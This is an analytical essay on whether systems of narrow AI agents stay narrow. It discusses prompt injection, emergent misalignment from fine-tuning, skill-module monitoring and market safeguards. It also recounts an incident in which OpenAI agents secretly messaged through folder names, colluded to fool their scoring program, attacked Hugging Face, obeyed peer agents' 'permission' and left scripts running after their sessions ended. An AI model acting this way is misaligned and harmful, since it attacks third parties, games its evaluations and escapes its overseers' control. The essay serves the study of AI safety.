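The cases don't test impact penalties either, since METR and AISI describe no deduction for changing the world or gaining power. But we have reason to expect these penalties to fail too, because a large enough reward can outweigh an impact penalty, just as it can outweigh a KL penalty. The robot that had to cross a room lost 0.23 points for pushing a crate into a corner, which was enough to make it walk round the crate. It would push the crate if a fault in the reward gave it 2 points for doing so.

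A quantilizer's cap does not weaken in this way, even if better search or a larger error moves a harmful action to the top of the agent's list. A stronger agent could still get round the cap through repeated draws over a long task, or by building another agent without a cap.

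## Whether a system of narrow agents stays narrow

A supervisor of narrow agents can end up in charge of something general in two ways. The agents may have broader abilities than their roles suggest, or they may have limited abilities but become general by working together. The first is already normal, because most sub-agents run on general models. Whether a group becomes more general than its members depends largely on who controls the connections between them.

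### One model in many roles

When Drexler described his collection of AI services in 2019, developers usually trained a separate system for each job. A translation system had learned only to translate, so it needed no restrictions to keep it from writing software. Developers now mostly start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A typical sub-agent is one of these models with a role, a prompt describing its task and a list of tools. The agent that writes a report and the agent that checks it may be the same model with different instructions.

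Most sub-agents will be versions of a handful of foundation models, mainly because of cost. Suppose it costs £10 million to train a system from scratch for one job, while a foundation model costs £500 million to build and £1 million to adapt to each job. For 1,000 jobs, separate systems cost £10 billion and the foundation model costs £1.5 billion. The foundation model is cheaper for any number of jobs above 55. Few companies can afford the initial £500 million, so few such models will be built.

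This concentration makes it easier to inspect the models and to correct a fault at its source. But any fault that remains affects every agent built on the faulty model, including the critics. If the critics share a model that fails to recognise 10% of harmful plans, they will all miss those plans, and adding more critics built on the same model will not change this.

Developers still have a reason to specialise their models, since smaller models are cheaper to run. A company can shrink a model that only has to translate, but a supervisor needs broad knowledge to divide up unfamiliar work. The system's most powerful role is therefore likely to go to its least narrow model.

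### Skills, permissions and goals

A fully narrow agent has limited skills, permissions and goals. An agent can have one of these limits without the others. Suppose an agent that sorts a company's invoices runs on a foundation model that could also write malicious software. Its skills are broad, but its permissions are narrow because it can only read one folder and write to one spreadsheet. Its task is also narrow, though nobody can check directly whether training has left it with a broader goal.

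The usual ways of making an agent narrow secure different limits.

| Practice | Narrow skills | Narrow permissions | Narrow goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A role described in the prompt | No | No | Requested, not enforced |
| A tool list enforced by software | No | Yes, if no tool has unplanned uses | No |
| A fresh copy with a time limit | No | For memory and time only | Partly, since long plans gain less |
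| Fine-tuning on one task | No, most old skills remain | No | Uncertain |
| A small model trained for one job | Yes | No | Probably |
| Removable skill modules | Yes, if the skill stays in its module | No | No |

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes how an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or a shared database, and an agent that reads them may obey. Some of these limits protect against this better than others. If an invoice contained such instructions, the sorting agent might follow them despite its prompt, and it would have the skills to do a lot of damage. Its narrow permissions would still prevent it from emailing the company's accounts to a stranger. CaMeL, a system the paper cites, uses a separate program to control where data can go, so the restriction holds even after an attacker has misled the model.

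Enforced permissions are the most dependable of the easy measures, but an agent with few tools can still have broad permissions. For example, an agent whose only tool runs any code it writes can do almost anything its computer allows.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The usual way to specialise a foundation model is fine-tuning, which continues its training on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without disclosing them to the user. Training on this narrow task also led the models to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

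Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They found moderate to high overlap between the changes fine-tuning made to a model's internal activity on training questions and on test questions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to push the whole model in one direction instead of altering a single skill. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would later answer badly, so developers might be able to use that activity to choose their tests.

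*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates for three models, each fine-tuned on one subject. After the fine-tuning, the models answered 168 questions outside their subjects, eight times each. Researchers in this field usually train such models on bad advice.

| Subject of fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 26.8% |
| Finance | 34.5% |
| Sport | 27.3% |

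Another test used pairs of answers written by the medical model, one acceptable and one misaligned. Fine-tuning on any of the three subjects moved the model towards the misaligned answer in nine out of ten new pairs. This suggests that the three models share a change, though ten pairs is a very small sample.

Not every model reacts like this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce the effect in 12 open models. Only two became misaligned consistently when training was repeated from different random starting points, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. Tice and colleagues, however, found it with all four sets of pretraining data they tried. If large models are more susceptible, supervisors may be at greater risk than the smaller models they direct.

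Remedies have had mixed success. Dubiński and colleagues tested three that developers use. All three made misaligned answers less common, but some models still gave them in particular contexts, including after harmless prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early removed the problem in one model but only hid it in another.

None of this shows that training an agent on good medical advice makes it dangerous. But developers can include bad examples by accident, or reward an agent for passing a faulty test. They therefore need to test a specialised agent on questions well outside its speciality.

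### Confining a skill to one place

The most direct way to get narrow skills is to train a small model for one kind of work. The agents that cooled buildings had neural networks that learned only from plant data. They could predict energy use but could not read text, so nobody could have used a message to give them another goal. Training a small model works well when a job has clear inputs and plenty of its own data, but it is harder for jobs that depend on language. The drug-discovery system Mozi was less accurate with a smaller general model than with a large one, although a small model that specialised in the subject might have done better.

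Another approach keeps the large model but confines a dangerous skill to a part that developers can remove. For example, they could label the training examples about viruses and use them to update mainly a virology module, so that the rest of the network learns little from them. They could then delete the module from a copy used to sort invoices. Methods of this kind include GRAM, SGTM and DEMix.

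Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, note that earlier work has confined skills to removable modules. They list four weaknesses of this approach: skills may leak into other modules, the model may lose some ability, developers may have to build the modules in from the start, and the approach has had little testing on the most advanced models. Leakage is hard to avoid because dangerous skills overlap with ordinary ones. Judging whether a web page is honest, for instance, requires an understanding of deception.

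In November 2026, Watts and Sokol proposed their own system, which would use the modules for monitoring as well as removal. A general "commander" would plan the work and send each piece of text to a general module or to specialist ones for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. An "interpreter" would turn the results into an answer. A monitor would record which modules were active and raise an alarm at suspicious combinations, such as virology with long-term planning and evading detection, and could then switch off the dangerous modules. Watts and Sokol want this because models such as GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

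The design is untested. It also recreates the supervisor problem inside a single model, because the commander has to stay general. Watts and Sokol would also split the commander into labelled experts, but they expect those experts' signals to be harder to interpret.

Removing a skill from one agent doesn't remove it from the system. If the invoice agent can query another agent about virology, it still has access to that knowledge.

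### General ability from limited agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that it may first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents, none of them general on its own.

In one example, a coordinating agent prepares a financial report by first asking a second agent to find market news and company filings. A third agent extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then combines the results. The group can produce the report even if none of its members could do so alone.

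Producing one report is far from general intelligence, and accounting firms divide their work in much the same way. Whether a system of narrow agents stays narrow depends on how easily the agents can form new teams. A network of 50 agents with different skills has 19,600 possible teams of three, and a network of 100 has 161,700. Most would be useless, but testing each agent separately does not test any of these teams.

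Common communication standards make new teams of agents easier to form. Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents could become general gradually, or suddenly when someone adds a better coordinator. The network might not need a coordinator if agents can find and buy one another's services. It could also include people who do small jobs for agents that set the objectives.

This change could be hard to notice because there would be no single model to test. One suggestion is to watch for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across many fields. Observers could track the hardest tasks that any team completes and how quickly new teams gain new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate and look for clusters that stay closely connected, since these might be developing into a lasting "intelligence core". The map would be hard to keep current because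 agents can be deleted, copied or replaced by others acting for them.

### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should trade services in a controlled market, with checks on everything that enters or leaves. Each agent would register a role, such as data analyst, and the market's software would grant it only the permissions for that role. Agents that run code could contact agents that hold data only through a monitored gateway. If activity rose too quickly, automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop the market, as they do on stock exchanges.

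Agents doing high-risk work would also pay a deposit, which they would lose if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent can gain £100 by misbehaving, and the overseer catches it 20% of the time. Misbehaviour is unprofitable only if the deposit is more than £500. If the agent gets better at hiding and the overseer catches it only 2% of the time, the deposit must exceed £5,000. A deposit also doesn't deter an agent that isn't trying to make money.

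Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the proposal. The market is valuable only if it affects the outside world, but dangerous behaviour could spread through any outside connection. The number of decisions could overwhelm human reviewers. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Agents may also learn to stay just below any fixed alarm threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the exact thresholds secret. Finally, whoever controls the market's central machinery could switch the safeguards off.

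### Design or accident

Drexler also expects general ability to come from many specialised systems, but he thinks dividing it up makes it safer. Part of the difference is that he describes a system somebody designs, whereas Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned with a network that grows without a plan as companies connect their agents for profit.

They also draw different conclusions from similarity between agents. Tomašev and colleagues mention that agents may be copies of one base model, which would reduce conflict among them and help them coordinate. Drexler lists similar histories and goals among the conditions that make collusion easier. Both claims can be true, since whatever helps agents work together on a permitted task could also help them collude.

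A deeper disagreement is whether a group of agents can have goals of its own. Drexler warns against imagining a single will behind a large system's behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of agents to companies, which can have beliefs and motives that differ from those of their employees. If they are right, checking that every agent has a harmless goal would not be enough to show that the group is safe.

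They agree with Drexler that distribution can have advantages. A group of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see messages between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one large network. This advantage depends on the agents using channels that regulators can see.

### An unplanned organisation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone created an unauthorised communication channel and used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed the coordination from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the messages. OpenAI published its own account on the same day.

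OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each had its own isolated computer, but they shared a store from which they could install software. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible. One agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could read the folder names, so it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had already set up a separate message board in another part of the store, which suggests that the idea did not depend on one unusual agent.

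By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Their main project was to find a general way to fool the program that scored their work. They had quickly worked out the answers to their tasks, but believed the program would also check how they had obtained them. It did not check this, so they gained nothing by continuing.

The morning after the board appeared, an agent with the same impossible task as the board's founder joined and took over the founder's notes. It had a much larger computing budget and became an organiser. While it was active, it gave out roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to the organiser.

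The agents also developed rules for claiming ownership of shared files, asking others to hold off and allowing objections before risky steps. When one shared file disappeared and its owner did not reply, another agent announced a countdown to give others time to veto, then restored the file. The owner later thanked it. The rules did not always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a more serious step, received none and went ahead. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents published keys for this.

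On 11 July, the group attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. About 700 agents took part, and a few coordinators assigned the others to different parts of the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours beforehand joined.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. But during the period studied, the group never found a general way to fool the scoring program, and the researchers could not tell how much of the coordination helped. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the agents ran on, to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that it may have made the agents' cooperation look more impressive than it was.

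### Why the agents cooperated

Bengio argues that agents trained to seek rewards have a reason to communicate whenever their goals overlap. The early messages fit this argument well. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved, so the agents had a common problem and could save effort by sharing what they knew.

Self-interest does not explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Near the end of their budgets, several set up scripts that would report on the scoring program after they had submitted their work and stopped running. These agents could not benefit from the reports, and one described the act as altruistic. But the agent that proposed the scripts still showed some self-interest when it removed a riskier script of its own because that script might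 have spoiled its result.

OpenAI attributes the habit to training. In some training tasks, agents have a tool for delegating work to other agents. OpenAI believes that they learned to cooperate in those tasks and then found other channels for cooperating in tasks without the tool. Its monitors recorded increasing unauthorised communication during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. This explanation accounts better for the sacrifices, though neither investigation tested it by training a model without the delegation tasks.

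Agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted permission with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, treating the message as a valid instruction. Some agents refused. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and declined to take part, but the others continued without it.

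Most of the conditions that Drexler thought would help collusion were present. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, many had similar tasks, and any agent that found the board could read the group's plans. The work did not require every agent to agree. Agents often understood each other's very short messages immediately, perhaps because they were so alike. The large number of participants mainly provided more workers, although it was supposed to make collusion harder.

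The incident therefore supports much of Drexler's account of when collusion is likely, but it counts against the assumption that a designer can create conditions that make collusion unlikely simply by starting agents separately. The board gave the agents a shared memory that outlasted any one of them. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July when it rebuilt the store, but agents were communicating there again by 8 July.

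### What the incident can show about narrow agents

These were general models with narrow assignments, so the incident shows that a narrow assignment does not guarantee narrow behaviour. It also shows that permissions can be broader than they look. The agents could post messages using only the access they needed to install software, because nobody had treated folder names as a communication channel. Giving each agent its own store would have closed that channel, but the agents found others.

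The market safeguards proposed by Tomašev and colleagues would have faced the same difficulty. A circuit breaker can slow transactions that pass through the market, but these agents had built a channel outside the system meant to contain them. The safeguards would also have had to cover the software store.

The case also gives some support to the idea that groups can acquire new abilities without anyone recognising it. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled the security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. The group showed some of the signs that Tomašev and colleagues describe, including coordination hubs and results that no single agent was likely to achieve. But its work was almost entirely about computer security, so it was not a patchwork AGI. Its members were also general to begin with, so the incident can't show that narrow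 agents would become general together.

It also doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because OpenAI had left out many of the protections that its customers' agents have. In a later test, using the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. Running many more agents can offset such an improvement. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents will do so is 86%. A hundredfold reduction in each agent's chance lowers this to 2%, but with a million agents at this lower rate, it rises to 63%.

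Agents with only narrow skills might have behaved very differently. A cooling controller could not have read the folder names, and a translation model without tools could not have replied to them. A team of language models that differ in training and skills is a harder case, because its members could still understand one another. To test whether they would cooperate as readily, researchers would have to give such a team a similar shared store and impossible tasks, and compare it with a team of identical models.
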